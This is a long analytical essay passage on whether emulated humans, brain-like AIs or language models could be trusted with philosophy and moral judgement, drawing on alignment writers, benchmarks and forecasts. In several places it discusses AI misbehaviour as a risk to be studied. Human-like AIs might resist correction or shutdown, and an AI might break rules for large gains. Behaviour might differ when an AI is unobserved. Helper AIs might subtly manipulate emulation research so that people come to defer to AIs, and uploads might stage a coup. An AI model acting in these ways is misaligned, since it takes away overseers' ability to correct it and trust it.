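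Carlsmith still finds the prospect of relying on AIs with strange motives extremely scary, and he wants people to move to something better as soon as they can. Strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict. An AI with an ambitious goal might obey every prohibition but find a harmful method that nobody had thought to prohibit, or it might decide that a large enough gain justified breaking a rule.

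Carlsmith's argument supports the case for a brain-like AI even if its drives are somewhat wrong. He calls motives "human-like" if they use human concepts, even if no human has those motives. A machine with too little sympathy could still understand lying as people do and refuse to lie. He also observes that the usual arguments for the danger of slightly wrong values would apply to small differences between humans, and even to one person at different ages. If those arguments were entirely sound, an emulation of somebody else's favourite philosopher would be as dangerous as a brain-like AI with drives in the normal human range.

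Likeness to humans makes another part of his plan harder, however. He wants AIs that let people correct them or switch them off, but he notes that humans generally resist death and brainwashing. An emulated person would have the same reasons to resist, and so might a brain-like AI with a full set of human drives. A less human-like AI might not resist. Builders who wanted both human judgement and complete obedience would need a combination that is rare in humans.

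Carlsmith still makes an exception for high-stakes cases that people can't judge for themselves, such as subtle manipulation, where he expects an AI to need a closer likeness to humans. These are the cases for which people want a philosophical machine, so his argument doesn't support the premise that small errors are harmless, but it is a reason to limit the machine's powers. A brain-like AI that only proposed arguments and left people to decide could be wrong about the widow without doing much damage, provided it didn't also manipulate them.

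### What could tests reveal?

Testers would first have to decide how closely an emulation must match the person it copies. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says that scientists have no agreed answer. He fears that people may hand over their decisions to a digital model that isn't really them.

The most informative tests might also be cruel. To find out whether an emulation stays honest under pressure, testers would have to put her under pressure, probably deceive her about the reason, and perhaps delete her if she failed. Bradley and Saad (2025) write in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that developers should avoid both creating dangerous AI systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. With a faithful emulation or a conscious brain-like AI, a precaution against danger could easily lead to mistreatment.

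The table gives a rough judgement of what testers could find out before anyone relied on the system.

| Failure | Design affected | Would testing reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A missing process weakens restraint or concern for others | Emulation | Partly. Friends might notice changed conduct, but interviews could miss it. |
| A machine-learned substitute causes slow drift | Emulation | Not in short tests. Long runs would show change, with no living original for comparison. |
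| Owners keep only the copies they agree with | Any | Not by testing the survivors. Records of the deleted copies would show it. |
| Power or self-modification changes a sound mind | Any | Hardly. Testers can't safely give it real power to see what happens. |
| A social drive is absent | Brain-like AI, reverse-engineered upload | Not by asking moral questions. Its conduct when it thinks nobody is watching might show it. |
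| A social drive is slightly too weak or strong | Brain-like AI, reverse-engineered upload | Sometimes, with many varied cases. Not where people have no verdict of their own. |
| Sound drives attach to the wrong people or customs | Brain-like AI | Yes, if testers come from outside the culture that raised it. |
| Greater speed or size changes how the drives work | Mainly brain-like AI | Only at full speed and size, when it may already be dangerous. |

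## Do language models make both routes unnecessary?

Nobody can yet test an emulated philosopher or a brain-like AI, because neither exists, but people already argue with language models about ethics. Engineers build these models without a brain scan or a theory of how the brain learns. They train a program to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing. They then adjust it using problems whose answers a computer can check, in fields such as mathematics and programming, and people's ratings of its answers.

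A brain-like AI would begin with human learning algorithms and drives but no knowledge, whereas a language model has a great deal of human knowledge but got it very differently from a child, without a body or a family. It is controversial whether this gives the model anything like human intuitions. Some researchers credit language models with human-like abilities, while others see shallow pattern matching. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces this dispute to older disagreements about the nature of language and thought. But people who want help with philosophy might not need to settle the dispute if the models' arguments and judgements were good enough.

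### How well do they argue?

In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser published an early test that is now mainly of historical interest. They had further trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett picked out his answer about half the time, when guessing would have succeeded a fifth of the time. Ordinary people could hardly tell the model's answers from a human philosopher's. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, takes such results to show that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, particularly for non-specialists. That seems too generous. The experiment showed that a model could sound like Dennett for a paragraph or two, but it didn't test whether the model's position would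 have changed when his would.

Later models are much better. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest article for the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog ranks them above most undergraduates but below doctoral students and professional philosophers. This ranking is one reader's impression and will soon be out of date.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, measured the narrower skill of judging critiques. They collected 951 critiques of arguments about ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and other subjects, and rated each by hand for how central a point it attacked, how strong the attack was, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was. Language models then rated the same critiques. When a model put two critiques of the same argument in the wrong order, its penalty was the gap between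 their human scores. Random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173. A version of GPT-3.5 from late 2023 did little better, at 0.158, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, had the lowest average penalty, at 0.080.

One argument in the collection is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The critique is plausible but mistaken, because that premise is only about what somebody believes. The second premise introduces the moral claim, because it implies that her moral beliefs are true. Three human raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

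Many models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This mode has greatly improved their mathematics and programming, but it hardly helped here. Claude Opus 4.1's penalty fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this mode mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over.

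Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, so a good score on this test mostly means agreeing with her. Critiques by models tended to be weak, and the team's long critiques were almost always strong, so a model might score well by recognising a style. The test includes nothing released after 2025.

### Do their judgements resemble people's?

A model could be a good critic and still have opinions that few people share. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compares more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science with simulated respondents produced by a language model. The average answers were close, but the simulated respondents were less inclined towards scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it is, and their answers were more coherent than people's.

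The resemblance is weaker for individuals. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers and asked them to answer the PhilPapers questions as each person would. The real philosophers' answers varied more, with a variance on a typical question 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the models' imitations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest, and GPT-5.1 produced the least variety. The models also tended to give specialists in a field similar views on questions where the real specialists disagreed. Training one small model on answers from the 2009 survey helped it reproduce which views go together, but made its answers even less varied.

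Part of this may come from the experiment's design, because Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most likely answer every time. Suppose that 62 per cent of philosophers believe in moral facts, as in the 2020 survey, and that a profile reveals nothing about which ones do. The best guess for each philosopher is then "yes", so a model would answer "yes" for all 277. Even a model with exact information about how divided philosophers are could produce this result. Anyone who used a language model to find out what people would conclude after reflection would have the same problem, because a single best guess doesn't show how much people disagree.

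David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University in London, asked models for their own answers to the survey. According to the university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agree with one another on questions that divide philosophers. For example, they favour vegetarianism or veganism, while philosophers split almost evenly on whether eating meat is acceptable. Freeborn is wary of calling these answers beliefs, since a model may be playing a role and may change its answers under pressure.

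Models appear to differ more when they have to decide what to do for a user. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test on ethical dilemmas in which Claude comes across as conscientious, Grok as obedient and GPT as pragmatic. This is compatible with the models' shared opinions, which might come from training on much the same text, because each company trains its own model in how far to go along with a request.

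A language model's answer to any one question usually falls within the range of human answers, but the models as a group seem to cover only a small part of that range. This might not matter to someone who wants a single adviser, but it would matter a good deal to someone who wants AIs to carry on human philosophy as a whole, with its rival schools.

### Centaur

Psychologists have tried to train a language model to choose as people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychological experiments, in which some 60,000 people made more than ten million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. The team trained only added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, and called the result Centaur.

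The team held back a tenth of the participants and checked how much probability Centaur gave to the choices those people made. It gave them about 64 per cent in a typical case, converted from the team's own measure, compared with about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and about 57 for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on a study of logical reasoning, a subject the team had kept out of its training, and on several other new tasks, including moral decisions. After the training, its internal activity also matched recordings of human brains more closely.

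Critics say that this is prediction without understanding. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a path towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", since it proposes no mechanism for thought and could in principle learn to predict data from any source. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, continuing a story about someone taking part in that experiment, though it accepts that such models may become very good at this. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues at the University of Bristol ran their own tests. The university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a person's.

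*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) makes the most telling criticism. It took the four tasks that Centaur predicts best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained. A person who had read that would press J. Centaur still predicted the choices that people had made under the original instructions, and did so better than the specialised models on all four tasks. It also beat them with no instructions at all. It did worse than with the real instructions, so the instructions had some effect on its predictions. But much of its success seems to come from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice or switch.

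How Centaur predicts people's choices doesn't matter if you only want predictions for a familiar experiment. But the method matters when conditions change, because a pattern that used to accompany human choices may stop doing so. Philosophers change conditions on purpose when they alter one detail of a case and ask whether the verdict should change.

### Why Dai doubts that machine learning will be enough

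Dai had earlier objected that philosophy gives a machine few examples to learn from and little feedback. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* quotes a 2023 remark in which he adds that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. The methods look different, at least on the surface, so he would find it suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to suit both equally well. A commenter under the same post says that scientific inference has an idealised mathematical description and mathematics has formal logic, both far from perfect, but that philosophy has nothing remotely like them.

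Another problem is that if human raters reward the philosophical answers they find convincing, training will favour whatever convinces them. No experiment would expose a persuasive but wrong argument about the moral status of pigs, so it could survive indefinitely, and each generation of models would get better at producing such arguments. Some critics reply that this is one case of a general problem, since AIs might also learn to produce economic policies that merely look good, and they would rather work on training AIs to be honest about everything. They may be right about where to put the effort, but a general solution that relied on checking answers would help philosophy least.

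Users may also be unable to tell good philosophy from bad. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a professional philosopher, doesn't want to judge each argument entirely on its face. He argued in July 2026 that expert human authorship is evidence that a text's view is worth thinking about, and better evidence than authorship by a language model. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports that he wants journals to reject AI-written submissions for this reason. Other philosophers eagerly use the models in their research, to the dismay of some colleagues, as Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) describes.

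Dai complained in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that virtually nobody else was interested in making AIs philosophically competent. The subject has since received a little more attention. In a 2026 interview on Forethought's podcast, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether AIs' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. Cooper and colleagues built their collection of critiques partly so that developers could train models to reason better about questions with no agreed answer.

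### Is philosophy really so different from science?

Timothy Williamson, until recently the professor of logic at Oxford, thinks that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. It pursues knowledge by broadly similar methods and advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers. If he is right, AIs that could automate science could automate philosophy too, and thousands of copies could work on its problems in parallel. The April 2026 post that draws this conclusion still sides tentatively with Dai. One commenter on the post observed that physicists and mathematicians agree on definitions and then get on with the work, whereas philosophers have to keep asking whether their concepts are any good while using them. Williamson's view seems to miss this difference.

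Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models are also better at judging philosophical critiques, as Williamson would expect. But thinking modes, which developers trained largely on mathematics and code, made little difference, which is closer to what Dai fears.

Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic for a different reason. Humans didn't evolve to solve Newcomb's problem, yet they can work on it, so he thinks an AI that can reason in general may also be able to do philosophy. He gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He also considers whether an AI might need to be conscious to understand some of these questions. He thinks models will probably pick up many human intuitions from text, and that if this isn't enough, people should build conscious AIs for the purpose. He therefore concedes that people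 might still need a more human-like machine, even with language models.

### Can people recognise better philosophy than they can write?

Most people who admire a great philosopher's work could not have written it. Bentham's Bulldog bases a plan on this. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions, until the AIs were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on.

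Cooper and colleagues rely on the related idea that philosophers on opposite sides of a dispute often agree about which arguments are important, even though they have settled few of their large disputes. For example, it is much harder to say whether utilitarianism is true than to see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is beside the point if the utilitarian has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases.

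Each step of the ladder has a weakness. A commenter on the Forethought article did not find it at all obvious that people recognise good philosophy better than they produce it. A grader that rewarded the critique about Aunt Dahlia would train its successor to make the same sort of mistake. If the graders at each stage were slightly biased towards simple principles, the bias would grow with each stage, and nobody on the ladder would be in a position to correct it. Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

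Bentham's Bulldog's favourite plan comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning, such as giving more weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test which rules work best where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and forecasting, and then trust the AIs that use those rules on philosophy. This would not need human graders. But forecasting could reward a strong preference for simple theories, and the same preference would lead an AI to dismiss its discomfort about deceiving a confused widow. Bentham's Bulldog admits that getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Another reader of the article suggested that people should also ask whether the AIs' rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves, but the plan would then rely on human judgement again.

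Bentham's Bulldog also suggests trusting AIs where different models and methods lead to the same conclusion. Their agreement would be good evidence if the models had reached the conclusion independently. Freeborn's results are a reason for caution. Today's models already agree on questions where philosophers don't, most likely because they learned from similar text.

### Predicting where a person's reflection would lead

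An AI might not have to do philosophy itself if it could predict what people would conclude. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes one way to do this. The method starts with a mathematical description of one person, derived from a detailed record of how she responds to things. It then defines an imaginary setting in which she has enormous computing power and as much time as she likes to think before writing down what an AI ought to value. The AI's goal is whatever she would write. The AI estimates the result without anyone having to run the process, much as an engineer can estimate the strength of a bridge without building it.

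This resembles the suggestion, in the comments on Dai's 2013 essay, to put a team of emulated researchers inside an AI's goal. It needs less technology than an emulation, but the description, like any imitation, could fit the whole record and still lead to somebody else's values.

An emulation of a careful and kind person could run faster than the original and still share that person's aims. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, takes this as proof that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one, and proposes to approximate the emulation by training an AI to imitate the person. A language model trained on someone's letters is a crude start, though much closer to the diary than to an upload.

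Predicting humans can replace being like them when people have already reacted to many similar cases or can check the prediction afterwards. The widow and the program that imitates her dead husband are an example. People have written a good deal about whether to correct someone with dementia who asks for a dead relative. A model that felt nothing about deception could learn from this writing that many people would be uneasy about the program, and which details would make them more so. The care home could then ask the widow's family whether the model had judged their feelings correctly.

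A reaction that nobody has had is much harder to predict. If a person makes a hundred copies of herself, should each of them have a vote? People have written stories about such cases, but no one has lived with the results. A language model will answer as fluently as it does about the widow, and nothing in the answer will show that it is a guess. The case would also be new to an emulated person or a well-made brain-like AI. But if the builders had copied the processes that produce human reactions, either one's reaction would come from those processes and wouldn't depend on a similar case in the record.

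The training data also contains no examples of what someone would conclude after thinking about ethics for a thousand years, since nobody has done it. Even the reflection that people have done is only partly recorded, because philosophers publish their finished arguments and leave out most of their doubts and abandoned drafts.

Small errors could also add up. If reaching a conclusion takes a hundred steps, each depending on the one before, and a model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, it has about a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right. This estimate is too pessimistic if later steps correct earlier mistakes or if many routes lead to the same conclusion, and too optimistic if the mistakes tend in the same direction. Centaur gives a typical human choice a probability of 64 per cent, so it gives a run of ten such choices a probability of about 1 per cent. Some of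 that uncertainty comes from the people themselves, who wouldn't make the same ten choices twice.

The model could instead work through the reflection step by step, writing down what the person would think next. This would be close to her thinking, and the model would need some equivalent of the hidden state that changes what she finds plausible. Training for prediction might produce such a state. When Centaur learned to predict choices, its internal activity became slightly more brain-like, although nobody had trained it to do that. But it also learned to rely on patterns that have little to do with the task, and its accuracy on familiar cases doesn't show which kind of learning produced it.

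For a harder test, researchers could train a model only on text from before 2010, give it individual philosophers' answers to the 2009 PhilPapers survey, and ask it which philosophers would change their minds by 2020. But so few philosophers seem to change their minds that a model could score well by predicting that nobody would.

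## Which route could be ready first, and does work on one speed up the other?

Timing matters to anyone who would rather leave philosophy to an emulated person or a brain-like AI than to a language model. The case for a brain-like AI rests on the assumption that people can understand the brain's algorithms sooner than they can emulate a brain. Forecasts are only a rough test of this assumption, because forecasters are predicting very different achievements.

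### What the forecasts count as success

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) gives an older estimate for emulation. Sandberg simulated the development of computing power, funding, scanning and neuroscience many times, with random variations, to see when emulation became possible. *Everything and More* reports the result as a 50 per cent chance by 2064. Hanson's *Computing cost floor soon* quotes an edition of the paper with a median date of 2059 and a 10 per cent chance of success before 2040, assuming that emulation ever arrives. Hanson objected that in the model computing soon stops getting cheaper relative to any budget an emulation project could have. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since Sandberg made it ten years before anyone had mapped the complete wiring of an adult fly's brain.

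Schons published a newer estimate in 2025. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, and says that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation 20 to 50 years later. He doubts that AI would shorten the work much, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* broadly agrees, but suggests that his estimate is for a generic brain whose synapses never change. An emulated philosopher who could study for a year and change her mind would come later still.

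Byrnes gives no separate date for brain-like AI. In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more than 20 years away at slightly under 50 per cent. AGI is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he expected language models to level off before they transformed the world, and AI with brain-like learning algorithms to overtake them. He therefore expects AGI and brain-like AI to arrive at nearly the same time. If he is wrong about language models, his AGI estimate is a poor guide to when brain-like AI will arrive.

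Forecasts for AI of any kind vary widely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given one of the earliest. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI having a successor built with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed dates of August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later median dates for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The institute has warned that, judging by recent test results, its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

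| What arrives | Forecast | Date | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human emulation | Sandberg, 2014 (historical) | 50% by 2064, if feasible | A running one-to-one model of the whole brain's functions, with a real or virtual body |
| Human emulation | Schons, 2025 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A first human model, probably unable to learn |
| Human emulation, with advanced AI's help | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 2026 | 6 to 12 months or more after AGI | An emulation of a person, including how neurons change over time |
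| Brain-like AI | Byrnes, 2026 | Slightly more likely than not by about 2046 | AGI, which he expects to be brain-like |
| AI of any kind | Clark, May 2026 | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | A successor built with no human involvement |
| AI of any kind | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | One system that passes set tests of conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game |
| AI of any kind | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car |
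| AI of any kind | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 2026 | Within 20 years, probably 5 to 10 | AGI, with no precise definition |
| AI of any kind | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 2047 or 2050 (medians) | Better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |

In the faster forecasts, AI that can do most research arrives well over a decade before a human emulation. The slowest forecasts are close to Schons's date for an emulation, but that date is optimistic, and the emulation probably couldn't learn. Even someone sceptical about AI progress has little reason to expect an emulated philosopher first.

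None of these forecasts compares emulation with brain-like AI directly. Byrnes puts brain-like AI first because an upload needs more. Suppose engineers already had a complete wiring diagram of a person's brain on the day that researchers worked out the brain's algorithms. They could build a brain-like AI almost at once, but an upload might take years more. The diagram might leave out something essential, such as information that neurons store by switching genes on and off. If the algorithms ran best on a chip in a different form than in the brain, engineers would have to translate the person's memories into a new format and might lose some. And if researchers still didn't understand a few parts of the brain, engineers could invent substitutes for them in an AI, but the substitutes might not work with memories that the original parts had formed.

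This argument is good for the learning algorithms but much weaker for the innate drives, because at the present rate researchers would take centuries to characterise all the cell groups that produce those drives. People may therefore be able to build a highly capable brain-like AI long before they can emulate anyone, but still not know how to give it human sympathy.

### If ordinary AI arrives before both

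An AI that was good at science might be able to finish either design for people. The acquaintance Dai mentions expects something like this. Developers would first build an AI that follows instructions and is safe enough to use as a researcher. It would work out how to emulate a brain, and volunteers would let it scan theirs. The emulated volunteers would then think about the questions the AI can't be trusted with, such as what humans owe to pigs or how to divide other star systems, and the AI would act on their conclusions.

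*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even a superintelligent AI would probably need two to four batches of laboratory-grown neurons to learn how neurons change with experience, and it would have to wait one to three months for each batch to mature. It would then scan and emulate at least one mouse, compare the emulation with real mice, and correct any mistakes before scanning a person. All this might take six months if nearly everything worked the first time, but more than a year is more realistic, and a careful team might want to test monkeys as well. The fastest schedule would need about $10 billion of equipment.

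An AI asked to design a brain-like AI could skip scanning a brain. But it would still have to find out how human social drives work, probably through animal experiments that also take time, so it might not finish much sooner.

One of the memo's objections to the plan is cost. An emulation might cost $40,000 an hour to run, 40 to 200 times what a skilled person charges for the same amount of work. This seems tolerable for philosophy, since ten emulated philosophers would cost about $3.5 billion a year, less than the equipment for the fastest scan. Time is a bigger problem. Emulations could probably run at no more than five times human speed, so a thousand years of reflection would take at least two centuries.

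Competition is a more serious objection. While one group waited for its emulations, others could keep improving ordinary AI, which would be cheaper and more capable. The plan therefore seems to need a worldwide halt to AI development until the emulations are ready. The author guesses that there is a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that a worldwide halt would be politically possible. Together, these guesses imply a 1 per cent chance that the plan could help.

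The author then estimates that, in that world, $100 million spent on emulation today would bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months. The head start helps only if the halt collapses during those 0.3 months. Suppose that emulations take 12 months to build and that the halt lasts 12 months on average, with the same risk of collapse at every moment. The chance that it survives for 11.7 months but not for 12 is e^(−11.7/12) − e^(−1), or about 0.9 per cent. A more fragile halt would probably have collapsed already, and a sturdier one would probably survive anyway, so the head start would matter less either way.

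The two 10 per cent figures are guesses, and the whole result depends on them. The author also considers only the years in which people first build superintelligent AI, and deliberately leaves out whether emulations could contribute to a long period of reflection afterwards. The calculation is a reason not to rush into emulation research, but not a reason to think that people would never want to defer to uploads.

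They might not trust the uploads. The same author thinks that a slightly wrong emulation could easily be "effectively drunk or insane", and that developers would by then have studied their AIs much more closely than anyone had studied an upload. A reviewer of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggested a use that requires less trust, in which an AI examines an emulation to infer what humans value. But an AI can already learn a great deal about human values from books and interviews, without anyone having to die for a brain scan.

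### The helpers could mislead us first

In Carlsmith's version of the plan, early, instruction-following AIs might help people to emulate brains, build more human-like AIs, enhance human thinking in some other way, or organise ordinary human deliberation better. If scanning brains took too long, people could still use the other options.

Emulation research would give these AIs many opportunities for the manipulation that worries him. For example, two rules for how synapses change might fit the data equally well, but one might produce emulated people who are slightly more inclined to defer to AIs. An AI that preferred this rule could recommend it and give a plausible technical reason. The researchers would rely on the same AI to explain the data, and they might never suspect anything. The emulated people would then sincerely conclude that humanity should trust its AIs.

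People can postpone most philosophical questions until the uploads are ready, but AIs that help with emulation research would need a good grasp of what humans count as manipulation, and the disposition to avoid it, before there was any human-like machine to consult. Building an ordinary AI that could be trusted with this research would therefore require solving part of the problem that people wanted emulations to solve.

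Dai had feared that it would be too late to stop AIs that lagged in philosophy. He later saw a slim chance that the AIs would realise they were bad at philosophy, understand why this was dangerous, and support a pause themselves. He thinks they will probably lack this self-knowledge too, but that it may be easier to teach than philosophy.

### How long would uploads have the field to themselves?

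If people instead uploaded someone before they had any other AI as capable as a human, the upload might have time to do something useful, depending on how they made it.

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes first imagines an emulation that runs perfectly but that nobody understands. If someone changes parts of it at random, it usually breaks. He thinks this would be a very good situation, because people could run many fast copies of someone intelligent and kind, and give them time to work out how to build safe AI. Rivals who stole the program would have the same person, and no obvious way to turn her into something else.

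He doesn't believe that anyone can build this. The reverse-engineered upload he thinks feasible has code that people can read and therefore change. An engineer could train a new system with ten times as many neurons in its cortex and replace all its innate drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price. The result would no longer be a copy of anyone. It might be much more intelligent than the original person but lack her reasons to care about other people.

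A responsible team wouldn't do this, but someone else would once the methods were public, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could keep them secret for long. He therefore expects any period with uploads but without other brain-like AI to last "at most a couple years", unless something strange happened, such as the uploads staging a coup. An upload running at five times human speed could do up to ten years of thinking in that time. That might be enough to make progress on a technical problem in AI safety, but philosophers have worked on the nature of consciousness for much longer without agreeing.

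### Is it safe to map a human brain?

Byrnes nevertheless wants researchers to map human brains. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he argues that a connectome would help people understand the innate drives much more than the learning algorithms. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, and because it is a snapshot, it gives only indirect evidence of the rule that produced the connections. Researchers have also studied small pieces of cortex for decades, and he doubts that a huge project would measure anything about them that a small laboratory hasn't already.

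In the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, most circuits remain unstudied, and a map would show researchers where to look first. *Mapping the brain for alignment*, from the science policy think tank IFP, makes a similar case, pointing out that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. People who train AIs therefore have no map of these circuits to help them design reward functions.

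Byrnes wants researchers to understand these drives before they understand the cortex, preferably long before. He thinks most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms are working in the opposite order. If they succeed, engineers will be able to build powerful learning systems before anyone knows how to make one compassionate. An emulation made at that point could also be as intelligent as the original person but would have the wrong innate drives. Byrnes imagines running such an emulation for about a minute, before it became completely deranged, and asking it what felt wrong. Its builders could use the answers to correct the drives and try again.

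A map of the human brain's wiring, or connectome, may come too late to change which route is ready first. In 2023 Byrnes thought it wasn't crazy to hope for a whole human connectome in the 2030s, but he now hopes for a basic one around 2040 or later. Someone who worked on the fly connectome told him that even expecting a mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic.

### Could half an emulation be worse than none?

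The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a broader objection to emulation research. It welcomes the prospect of a finished emulation, which could improve its own intelligence and help humanity avoid disaster, but objects to what researchers would produce before finishing one.

The author expects many partial brain emulations on the way to a whole one, because some features that make a brain capable are much easier to measure and copy than others. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as a partial emulation, even though it doesn't look like a mind, because it would contain the neuron's learning rule.

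AI developers are better placed than anyone else to use such a model. They don't need the rest of the person, since they can train the missing parts to do whatever is useful. If someone emulated a mouse, a company could copy the methods, make the cortex many times larger and train the result on its own tasks. The author compares this with AI safety research, where some ideas made AI more capable without making it safe. Solving all the problems of emulation would be excellent, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be bad, and a project that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

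A project could try to avoid the danger by copying a brain without learning how it works. It would scan every relevant detail, run the result and disband if the emulation failed. The author grants that this is logically possible but thinks no real project could stick to it. Every proposal for making emulation affordable involves leaving something out, and researchers can't know what to leave out without testing models of small parts. Tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. A project could leave out the processes by which neurons learn, but the author doubts that the result would be more useful than a language model.

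A project could in principle keep its partial results secret until it had emulated a complete person. But it would need many specialists for many years, and some would leave and take what they knew with them. Competitors would learn that emulation was possible even from a rumour that the project had succeeded with a mouse.

The author allows several exceptions:

- A crash programme might be worthwhile if, for example, other dangers made the risk acceptable.
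- An emulation that can't learn might turn out to be both easy to make and useful. One commenter suggests combining many copies, each of which works for only a few seconds or minutes, into a larger reasoning system.
- Brain mapping that doesn't try to work out the learning algorithms might do more good than harm.
- Another group, such as Flourish, might already have discovered the dangerous algorithms but not yet have turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to give away.
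- AI developers might find partial emulations much harder to use than the author expects.

Bostrom made an earlier version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He warned that work on emulation might instead lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without reproducing a person and might be especially unsafe. He also pointed out that if emulation did come first, people would probably still build superintelligent AI later. They would then have to survive both transitions, although the emulated people might help with the second.

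### How strong is the objection?

One commenter on the 2026 essay argued that AI companies can easily make their systems more capable without help from emulation. The author's answer seems right. People want an emulated human because she could do something that existing AIs can't. A project that puts that ability into a computer will probably have put part of it there earlier, in a form others can use. The problem would be worse during a worldwide halt, since emulation research would let people go on discovering powerful algorithms.

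*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if $100 million were spent on emulation. On its central guess, neuroscience is responsible for about 3 per cent of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7 per cent of the world's annual spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2 per cent of a year, or less than a day. A higher estimate, which allows for a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, is about four days.

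These figures are consistent with the essay, because they describe the effect of an average sum of money, whereas the essay is about projects that get close to their goal. A typical emulation project might do almost no harm because it would achieve almost nothing. But if someone thinks a particular project has a real chance of producing an emulated philosopher, they can't dismiss the danger by citing the low average, because the progress that would make the project succeed would also make it dangerous.

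Byrnes agrees with the essay about projects that aim to emulate a whole human, and disagrees mainly about mapping. He accepts that mapping might speed up AI slightly, but thinks its benefit to safety is worth that risk. The essay's author replies that many people have made such trade-offs, usually with bad results, and that funders have been unable to tell the good ones from the bad. This dispute stems from a disagreement about how long people can delay AGI. The author thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it substantially. Byrnes thinks a permanent halt would require an end to basic AI research everywhere, which he considers extremely unlikely, so he wants slow projects such as mapping to start now.

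### What follows for brain-like AI?

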